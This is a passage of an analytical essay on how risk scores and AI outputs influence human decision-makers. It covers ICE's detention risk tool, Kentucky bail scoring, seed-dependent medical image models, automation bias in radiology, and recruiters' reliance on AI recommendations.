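ICE decides whether to detain people while immigration courts consider whether to deport them. In 2012 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, which was meant to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond, and it began using the tool nationwide in early 2013. In *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish reconstruct how the tool worked, using documents they obtained by suing the government. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, had first said it held no records on the risk formulas. The documents it eventually released contained no evidence to justify the choice of risk factors or their weights.

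The tool scored each person on public safety and flight risk, and classified each score as low, medium or high. It combined the two classifications into one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, leave the decision to a supervisor, or release. An ICE officer could agree or disagree with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision.

ICE changed the tool repeatedly, so the same record could lead to different results. In 2013, a hypothetical man with two recent traffic offences, worth 2 points each, and strong family ties would have been a low risk to public safety and a low flight risk, and the tool would have recommended release. In January 2014, ICE lowered the maximum score for a low public safety risk from 4 points to 3. He would then have been a medium risk, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor. In February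 2015, ICE stopped counting most traffic offences, which would have made him a low risk to public safety again.

Some of these changes were meant to make the tool agree with the people using it. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE made the January 2014 revision so that supervisors would override fewer recommendations. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016 and also concluded that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool. As in college admissions, agreement between staff and software is therefore poor evidence that the software influenced the staff.

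The February 2015 revision followed a new Obama administration policy that made recent arrivals a priority for enforcement. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to a person's flight-risk score, while most family and community ties no longer counted. ICE also removed the option of recommending bond. On 5 June 2017, under the Trump administration, it removed the option of recommending release.

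ICE did not announce the 2017 change, but the department later said, in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), that it had removed the "release" recommendation to bring ICE's procedures into line with an executive order on immigration enforcement. Defense One reported that the tool now always recommended detention. This was not quite right, because the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor.

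### Releases before and after June 2017

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions shortly before and after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent. A gradual shift in attitudes or in the kinds of people ICE arrested would not easily explain a sudden drop on the date of a software update.

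Officers continued to follow recommendations to detain almost as often as before, although the tool now made many more of them. Hausman reports that even before June 2017, officers virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain, but they overrode well over half of the recommendations to release. In one criminal bail setting he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool more closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. After the change, supervisors became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

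Staff accepted nearly all recommendations to detain but rejected most recommendations to release, so they were not simply deferring to the software. Removing the release recommendation took away the advice they were least inclined to follow, yet releases still fell by 5 points, or half.

### Why the tool's own effect is uncertain

On 5 June 2017, ICE changed the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendation, and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The new version recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman acknowledges that he cannot separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations. In Kentucky, by contrast, the same answers produced the same points and band before and after the law.

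Policy was also changing outside the software. The new administration issued its executive order in January 2017 and followed it in February with instructions to treat all immigration violations alike. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), a report on New York, found that supervisors' override rate for people with a low public-safety risk rose from about 15 per cent in February 2017 to almost 40 per cent in May. ICE removed the release recommendation in June. The software change may have been partly a response to decisions supervisors were already making.

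Court records show this shift in more detail. In 2018 the New York Civil Liberties Union sued for records of the tool in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. In a separate case in 2020, its lawyers submitted *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), which analyses 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office. The next table covers people the tool rated low-risk for both flight and public safety. The declaration does not split 2017 at the date of the change, but its annual figures and its totals for the two periods are enough to calculate each part.

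| Period | People rated low-risk on both | Tool recommended release | Released without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 179 (54%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 29 (23%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

In the declaration, Hausman stated that the change in the tool's recommendations "precipitated" the change in final decisions. The table supports this only in part. In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for nearly everyone in this group, but ICE released only one in five. At least 117 of the 148 recommendations to release did not lead to release without bond. The release rate had already fallen by about half, from 42 to 20 per cent, before ICE altered the software, so the new version cannot have caused that fall.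 It may have caused much of the later fall to almost zero.

After June 2017, the tool referred most of these people to a supervisor. In 2018, it recommended detention for 19 of the 163 and referred the other 144, but ICE detained 158 without bond. Once the software stopped advising release, supervisors in New York were mostly making their own decisions or following policy from above. Nationally, by contrast, referrals became less common and recommendations to detain became much more common.

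In June 2024, the department's Inspector General reported that ICE had not carried out the risk assessment for 33 per cent of the people it detained. According to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, 9 of 25 field offices had completed fewer than three-quarters of their required assessments. The Inspector General criticised ICE for failing to use the tool consistently to prevent the release of high-risk people, whereas Evans and Koulish object mainly to its use in detaining people who posed little risk. The Deportation Data Project has since published individual arrest and detention records up to October 2025, which it too obtained through litigation. To measure the tool's current influence, researchers would also need to know what it recommended for each person.

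### Policy or arbitrary variation?

There is a good case for treating the change in Kentucky as policy rather than arbitrary variation. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and it was entitled to ask judges to use money bail less. A judge who complied was not mistaking noise for information about a defendant. If two defendants with the same record received different decisions in May and July 2011, the state could explain to both of them that the law had changed.

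The same defence is weaker for ICE. Officers are expected to carry out their agency's policy, but the regulations require case-by-case decisions about people whom ICE may release. Koulish and Evans argue that ICE broke this requirement by detaining nearly everyone, whatever their risk. Even if ICE's leaders had been entitled to adopt such a policy, it was misleading to present it to staff as the result of an individual risk assessment. Hausman argues that agencies should make such policy changes openly, just as they would if no software were involved. Still, the 2017 change was not arbitrary in the way a random seed is, because officials chose it to increase detention, and detention did increase.

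The position of the cut-off is harder to defend to the individual. Any rule that divides people by score must draw a line somewhere, and a legislature may reasonably accept that some people will fall just on the wrong side of it. But that does not explain why a particular defendant is above the line, which depends on how many points each answer carries. Kentucky had changed those points less than three months before the law took effect.

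Until 18 March 2011, a pending case was worth 5 points rather than 7, a failure to appear was worth 4 rather than 2, and the high-risk band began at 13. Suppose one defendant has a pending case, has missed a court date and is on probation for a violent felony conviction, but his other answers are all favourable. The change lowered his score from 14 to 12 and moved him from high to moderate risk. Suppose a second defendant has a pending case, previous misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug abuse, no verified address and no means of support. Her score rose from 10 to 14, which moved her from moderate to high risk. From June, the law recommended release without money bail for him but not for her. Under the old points, it would have recommended this for her but not for him.

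Albright's estimates indicate how much such a difference could matter. When a defendant moves from 14 points to 13 with no change in her record, the judge hears a lower risk band and, since June 2011, a recommendation. After the law, the gap in release without money bail across this line was 12.7 percentage points, but part of it may reflect differences in felony convictions. Allowing for that, the move would raise the chance of release without money bail by about 6 to 13 percentage points, an algorithmic sensitivity of 0.06 to 0.13. The law added about 6 percentage points to the effect of crossing the line, so a deliberate policy can make decisions depend more on an arbitrary feature of the score.

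This range comes from comparing different defendants, not from showing judges two scores for the same one. Kentucky's records may allow a closer test. A new version of the tool replaced the old one on 18 March 2011, and Albright left out the months before then so that the scores would have the same meaning throughout her study. Researchers could calculate both versions' scores for each defendant, then check whether decisions changed on that date for people whose risk band differed between the versions, compared with people whose band stayed the same. They would first have to establish that the two versions were about equally accurate. Since the recommendation did not yet exist, any effect would come from the risk band alone.

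## Medicine: clinicians shown altered AI output

Retraining a medical model with a different random seed can change the diagnosis it gives a patient. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found that two models differing only in their seed disagreed on 0.4 to 11 per cent of images, depending on the task and the type of model. Other experiments show that doctors often follow wrong AI output, and that radiologists can miss cancers they would have found unaided. But those experiments compare right output with wrong output, or output with none, so they do not measure the effect of choosing between two sound models. The closest estimate, from radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities, suggests that a 20-point difference between two models would shift a radiologist's own estimate by about 5 points.

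### Fifty models that differ only in their seed

Lockfisch and colleagues trained four types of neural network on each of five kinds of medical image: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, scans of the retina and chest X-rays. They started with networks already trained on everyday photographs and replaced the last layer, which turns the features of an image into a diagnosis. They trained each combination of image and network 50 times, changing only the seed, which set the new layer's starting values. This isolates arbitrary variation better than the admissions experiment, whose two models were trained on different years' records, but no clinician saw the results.

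The models' predictions differed least for images of blood cells. With one type of network, all 50 models gave the same prediction for 98.8 per cent of the images, and two randomly chosen models differed on 0.4 per cent. The predictions differed most for breast ultrasounds. With another type of network, all 50 models gave the same prediction for only half of the images, and two randomly chosen models differed on 10.6 per cent.

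The two measures differ so much because a single dissenting model breaks unanimity. Suppose that 45 of the 50 models classify a lump as benign and 5 classify it as malignant. The probability that two models drawn at random agree is

(45 × 44 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.82

This patient therefore has an 18 per cent chance of getting a different diagnosis from a second model.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often it will disagree with alternative models. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, two models trained separately should disagree about as often as each is wrong. This roughly holds for the breast ultrasounds, where the models in the last example were wrong about 12 per cent of the time. On chest X-rays, the models were wrong about 17 per cent of the time but disagreed on only 3 or 4 per cent of the diagnoses, because they mostly made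 the same mistakes, as did the models predicting reoffending in Catalonia.

Some of the models may not have been equally good. Lockfisch and colleagues treated two models as equivalent if the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped, which is a lenient standard when the test set is small. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, and models whose accuracy differed by as much as 16 percentage points met the standard. A stricter test, which uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, found differences between many more models. For one type of network for CT scans, it ranked the best model above all but 12 per cent of the others. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from using a worse model, and a hospital that had trained only one model would not know whether it was a good one.

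### Combining models before a clinician sees the output

A hospital can reduce the effect of the seed by training several models and displaying their average. If a patient's predicted probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* separately trained models varies with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. For example, if the standard deviation is 6 percentage points for single models, it is about 2.7 for averages of five. Averaging does not correct mistakes that all the models share, and a patient close to a cut-off can still fall on either side of it.

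Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter remedy, using groups of models, or ensembles, that gave a diagnosis only if every model agreed and otherwise left the case to a clinician. They report that ensembles of as few as five models substantially reduced disagreement and made the remaining diagnoses more accurate. For CT scans with one type of network, agreement rose from 95.9 per cent between single models to 97.6 per cent between ensembles of ten. But the ensembles diagnosed fewer cases, and for breast ultrasounds, agreement fell with two of the four types of network.

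Even if an ensemble abstains unless its models all agree, the random seed can still determine whether the radiologist sees any output. If 90 per cent of all possible models would classify a lump as benign, five models chosen at random would all agree about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). Two such ensembles would almost never give opposite diagnoses, but there is a 48 per cent chance that one would give a diagnosis and the other would abstain.

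If the AI abstains on disputed cases, a human expert decides them without seeing one of the disputed answers. Meyer and colleagues' respondents preferred to have an expert decide such cases. The hospital would need to make an abstention look different from an all-clear, because the absence of a warning can also affect radiologists' judgements.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

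Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly with a right suggestion and 20 per cent with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

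These gaps are not estimates of algorithmic sensitivity. The correct and incorrect suggestions seem to have appeared on different mammograms, and those with incorrect suggestions may have been harder to classify. Ten correct suggestions in a row may also have made the readers trust the AI more than usual. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the suggestions did not come from a working product, so the results cannot be applied directly to practice.

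In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were understandable mistakes. One highlighted a natural widening where a small artery branches off, and another highlighted an artery that splits and rejoins. The table shows the readings of falsely marked scans alongside the results from Dratsch and colleagues.

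| Readers' experience | Mammograms classified correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms classified correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the aneurysm study, algorithmic sensitivity was about 0.40 for inexperienced readers, 0.13 for moderately experienced readers and zero for the most experienced. These figures count "unremarkable" as the favourable decision and assume that readers would have judged an unmarked scan as they did without AI. Experience reduced the effect in the mammography study and seems to have removed it in the aneurysm study. But each aneurysm figure comes from only 30 readings, so a moderate effect on experts remains possible.

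### Cancers that a commercial tool did not mark

Researchers planted the errors in many of these experiments, but commercial tools also make mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study, published in July 2026, by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues. Ten mammogram readers interpreted cases without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. The 60 cases in the final analysis included 14 cancers that the tool did not mark and 14 normal mammograms on which it marked a region.

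The median reader detected 71 per cent of the unmarked cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it. Eye tracking also showed that readers paid slightly less visual attention to these images when using the tool. If the unaided readings again stand in for the alternative output, sensitivity to the AI output was about 0.32. The true difference in detection between marked and unmarked cancers could be larger, because a correct mark might have raised detection above 71 per cent.

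Readers did not follow the false marks in the same way, and correctly cleared 39 per cent of the falsely marked normal mammograms, up from 21 per cent without AI. The tool gave each mark a score, and low scores may have reassured them. In one normal case with marks scored at 35, 35 and 10 per cent, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI and two did with it. Chen and her colleagues conclude that readers may dismiss false marks, and that manufacturers should therefore focus on avoiding missed cancers.

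The pattern was reversed in child protection, where a low score rarely stopped an investigation that the file supported. A call worker who sees a low score still has a written allegation to consider, whereas a radiologist first has to find the evidence in the image, and may be less likely to find it if the AI hasn't marked it.

The tool marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100. A new version that lowered a region's score from 11 to 9 would remove the mark, although the scores are almost the same. The reader would see a difference like the one Chen and her colleagues tested.

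### Biased models and flawed advice from chatbots

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied errors that followed a consistent pattern. They gave clinicians nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Participants estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause, and decided two cases without AI as a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). The study covered hospitals in 13 American states. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports data from more than 450 clinicians, while AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives a total of 572 participants.

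Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the study, clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Explanations did not prevent this loss of accuracy. They did show that the biased models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

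The two results imply that accuracy differed by roughly 16 points between good and bad output. This difference cannot be converted into algorithmic sensitivity because it does not measure the rate of any particular decision. It is also an average over all participants, so it does not show whether bad output affected experienced participants less.

Language models present a similar risk, because a mistaken diagnosis can come with a fluent explanation. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group was offered advice without errors, and the other was offered advice with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The second group reasoned significantly worse about the diagnoses. About 70 per cent of participants consulted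 ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, its effect on them was about 1.4 times the average for the whole group.

Specialist knowledge seems to limit the effects of language-model advice, good or bad. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians recognise rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased lists greatly reduced the benefit.

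AI output can also change a doctor's action without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested how wrong estimates of breast cancer risk affected radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of the residents' BI-RADS categories, but they did lead to worse decisions about what to do next. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where residents chose the correct category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose a wrong category but the right management in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A study of how different models affect doctors could therefore miss changes in treatment if it recorded only diagnoses.

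### How far radiologists move towards an AI's probability

The experiments so far mostly used outright mistakes, but two comparable models may differ only in degree. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) measured how 227 professional radiologists responded to probabilities from an AI when reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw the AI's estimates of how likely various abnormalities were, and sometimes saw the patient's clinical history. They then gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

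Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent. It did not make them more accurate on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Giving them the clinical history improved their accuracy.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared 68 of the radiologists' readings of the same X-rays with and without AI. They described the result in terms of odds, where a probability of 60 per cent means odds of 3 to 2. Leaving out a constant, their best-fitting model is

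log odds (with AI) = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.87 × log odds (without AI)

The AI's evidence is the amount by which its output should shift the odds. If the AI and the radiologist had independent information, the correct weight for each would be 1. The radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's probability as independent of their own judgement, when both came partly from the same image. Suppose a radiologist suspects fluid in the lungs because of a shadow, and the AI gives a high probability because of the same shadow. The AI's output then adds little new evidence, but the radiologist becomes more confident, as if a separate test had confirmed the diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of assessments, this mistake led radiologists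 to change their probability in the wrong direction.

The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen if a hospital changed models. Suppose one model gives a patient a 40 per cent probability of an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees it settles on 30 per cent. If a second model gives 60 per cent, the AI's odds are 2.25 times as high. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI, the radiologist's odds would be about 1.23 times as high (2.25 to the power 0.26), which would raise the radiologist's estimate from 30 to about 35 per cent. With full weight on the AI, the estimate would rise to 49 per cent. The simpler figure of 18.3 per cent implies a similar effect, because if radiologists moved that fraction of the way towards whichever number they saw, a 20-point difference between models would lead to a difference of about 4 points in their estimates.

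This calculation shows how much an estimate would change, but a decision changes only if the estimate crosses the radiologist's threshold. In this example, a radiologist who recommends follow-up above 33 per cent would make a different recommendation, but one whose threshold is 20 or 50 per cent would not. The algorithmic sensitivity of decisions therefore depends on how many patients are close to the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the weights would be the same for a second model, which Agarwal and colleagues did not test.

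Agarwal and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists relied on the AI too much. The form of the output may explain part of the difference, since a probability of 55 per cent signals doubt and a suggested category does not. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests displaying probabilities as a safeguard. Agarwal and colleagues also prepared their participants differently, giving them data on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output. Both results could also hold at once, because a radiologist who generally gives the AI too little weight can still follow it when it is wrong.

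Showing radiologists the AI's predicted probability made them more accurate when it was close to zero, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range, where comparable models are also likely to disagree most. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. An ensemble that abstains when its models disagree would divide the cases similarly.

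### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The main objection to using these experiments as evidence about arbitrary variation is that a planted error is usually larger than the difference between two versions of a model. This is true of probabilities, which may differ by only a few points between versions, but less true of categories and marks. In the breast ultrasound data, changing the random seed could change a result from benign to malignant, which is as large as any planted error.

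Such changes tend to happen in ambiguous cases, where the evidence gives no reason to doubt either answer, as with two sound scores for the same family. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check. Experiments with planted errors may therefore underestimate how strongly doctors respond in each disputed case.

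These experiments exaggerate how often the problem arises. The output was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and for 28 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham study. If two models disagree about 5 per cent of patients, and algorithmic sensitivity among those patients is 0.3, always showing the more favourable output instead of the less favourable one would change the number of favourable decisions by 15 per 1,000 patients.

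Test readings also lack the safeguards of a clinic. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, so the second may find a cancer that the first missed. If the programme investigated whenever either reader flagged a mammogram, and the readers' misses were independent, the Nottingham detection rates imply that two readers would find 92 per cent of the unmarked cancers without AI (1 − 0.29²) and 63 per cent with it (1 − 0.61²). The tool would still reduce detection by 29 points, almost as much as for a single reader. If both readers tended to miss the same cancers, the second would help less. A second reader who could not see the tool's output would offer better protection.

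Doctors might also take more care when a real patient could suffer. Agarwal and colleagues found that a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of AI. Their participants also read the X-rays about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. A bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient, but there is also evidence from the treatment of real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drug treatment.

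### Software updates and repeated answers

A hospital software update can change results for individual patients even when overall accuracy stays stable. Lockfisch and colleagues replaced one type of network with a version that had almost four times as many parameters. On chest X-rays, average accuracy hardly changed, from 83.0 to 82.8 per cent, but in about 5 per cent of cases the 50 models went from agreeing unanimously to disagreeing, or the reverse. On retinal scans, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points and the models became unanimous on about 10 per cent more of the images. The change on retinal scans is an improvement rather than arbitrary variation, although it could still make the diagnosis worse for some patients. Lockfisch and colleagues did not study how either change would affect doctors' decisions, which they identify as an important question for future research.

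Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two doctors who describe the same patient in the same way may receive different diagnoses, even from the same version of a model. The ChatGPT trial compared sound advice with advice that the researchers had altered, which is a larger and more deliberate difference than this random variation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) varies the format in which a model explains its diagnosis, which comes closer to the variation between ordinary answers. A direct test would collect many unedited answers to the same case and show each doctor one at random.

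A screening programme could test an update in the same way, by randomly choosing which version's marks to display for each mammogram. If the two versions' marks differed on 3 per cent of mammograms, 10,000 mammograms would provide 300 informative cases. Few of those women would have cancer, so the programme could measure the effect on how many women it recalled for further tests long before the effect on missed cancers.

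## Hiring and public administration: advice assigned at random

The medical experiments mostly compared correct output with incorrect output. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua instead randomly assigned professional recruiters to one of two algorithms, one right about 85 per cent of the time and the other about 75 per cent. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50 per cent longer on each application and rejected far more of its advice. But recruiters in both groups knew how accurate their AI was, so the experiment mainly shows how professionals respond to a model's known accuracy. Experiments in public administration raise the possibility that a score has little effect on decisions about most people but a large effect on decisions about a stereotyped minority.

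### Recruiters with a stronger or weaker AI

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, all with at least a year's experience, to decide which applicants for a software engineering job to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at mathematics.

Each recruiter assessed 44 applications. They assessed the first four without AI and the next eight with it. After each of these 12, the recruiter learned whether the decision had been right. The main analysis uses the remaining 32. Some recruiters, however, had no AI at any stage, and others had a "perfect" one that reported the right answer. Software engineers had written the two imperfect algorithms for an earlier study.

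The table adds the estimated effects of each AI to the averages for recruiters without one.

| AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions that matched the AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | about 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a good AI tempts people to stop paying attention. In support of this, recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time. However, they did not open significantly more sections of each application, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about the same evidence.

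### Did the stronger AI make recruiters worse?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with high-quality AI were right about 2 percentage points more often than those with none, although the difference is not statistically significant.

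The evidence that they did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI is also thin. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5. The difference came close to significance (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06) only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The weaker AI may therefore have improved recruiters' confidence more than their choices.

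Recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, instead of 74, if they had accepted every recommendation, so following it too much does not explain their poor results. The rates in the table imply that they corrected about half of its mistakes but rejected more than a fifth of its correct recommendations, which were far more common.

The same calculation for the weaker AI suggests that recruiters corrected more than nine in ten of its mistakes and rejected about three in ten of its correct recommendations. These figures are approximate, but the first is surprisingly high, because people who misjudge more than a quarter of applicants unaided would not normally catch nearly every error. Perhaps the weaker AI mostly made mistakes about applicants whom recruiters found easy to judge. If so, its users did well partly because its mistakes were easier to spot,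 and not only because they were more alert. Two equally accurate models could differ in the same way, and the one with the more obvious mistakes would be safer to use.

Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. The weaker AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable HR experience and by less than half a point among the others. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect differed between the two groups.

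### Could recruiters tell which model they had?

The recruiters' instructions stated how accurate their AI had been in earlier tests, so the experiment does not show that recruiters can judge a model's quality for themselves. They would have learned little from the eight practice cases with AI. If mistakes fell at random, the weaker AI would make no more of them than the stronger one in about 42 per cent of trials that short. If a vendor replaced a model with an equally accurate one, recruiters would probably not notice and would go on trusting the new scores as much as the old.

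Dell’Acqua's mathematical model suggests how an arbitrary difference could then affect a decision. A recruiter sees a score *s* between 0 and 1 and works out the probability that the applicant is good:

P(good) = *p* × *s*^(*a*−1) / [*p* × *s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

Here *p* is the share of good applicants, and *a* is the precision of the AI. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking the application costs *C*. The recruiter checks only if the probability that the applicant is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise relies on the score.

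Suppose that half of applicants are good, *C* is 0.2 and *a* is 3. A score of 0.6 means a 69 per cent probability that the applicant is good, so the recruiter checks the application. A score of 0.7 means an 84 per cent probability, so the recruiter arranges an interview without checking. If two comparable models gave these scores to the same weak applicant, whether the recruiter discovered the weakness would depend on which model was used. If the recruiter thought the AI was less precise, with *a* equal to 2, the probabilities would be 60 and 70 per cent, and the recruiter would check in both cases. Lower trust in a model can therefore make decisions less sensitive to arbitrary differences in scores.

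In the mathematical model, checking always reveals the truth. Recruiters without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time, so checking would offer less protection in practice.

Dell'Acqua does not report an estimate of algorithmic sensitivity among applicants on whom the two AIs disagreed, but researchers could calculate one from the experiment's data. It would need careful interpretation, because recruiters had been given different reasons to trust their AI.

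### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. In 2023 they published three Dutch experiments on it, two with citizens and one with civil servants.

In the first, citizens considered predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. The predictions came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore report no evidence of automation bias. This is a narrower test than asking whether people follow wrong advice at all, since participants could have trusted both sources too much.

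The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The selective adherence disappeared in the third experiment, which used a larger sample of civil servants. This experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Training or experience could also explain the result, and it is hard to tell which mattered without a comparable test from before the scandal.

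Selective adherence can be hard to see in an average. Suppose that two models disagree about 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority. Recruiters who see the higher score interview 40 per cent of both groups. The lower score doesn't change the rate for majority applicants, but it cuts the rate for minority applicants to 20 per cent because it confirms a stereotype. The overall interview rate falls only from 40 to 38 per cent.

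| Applicants | Number | Interviewed when the higher score is shown | Interviewed when the lower score is shown | Algorithmic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Minority | 100 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 38% | 0.02 |

If an employer chose at random which score to show, the overall estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03, so an effect of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The overall effect is small because the harm to the minority is averaged over a much larger majority, not because opposite effects cancel out. A separate estimate for the minority could reveal the harm, but with 100 people its standard error would be about 0.09. The admissions experiment had the same problem with its estimate for underrepresented minorities.

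Professionals may also filter advice through their own view of a case. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their intuitive professional judgement, and adding explanations did not increase their trust. Switching between two models should have little effect on officers who behave this way, much like the Douglas County caseworkers who explained away scores they disagreed with. But if an officer's judgement is biased, a fairer model will not correct that bias.

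### Biased recommendations and inexperienced screeners

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people's choices followed biased hiring recommendations very closely. The participants were 528 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and they most often reported having a small amount of experience in hiring and managing employees. HR Dive, a trade publication, described the study as research into recruiters' decisions.

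Participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Wilson and colleagues had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to test participants' attention. The researchers excluded the 15 per cent of rounds in which participants failed this test.

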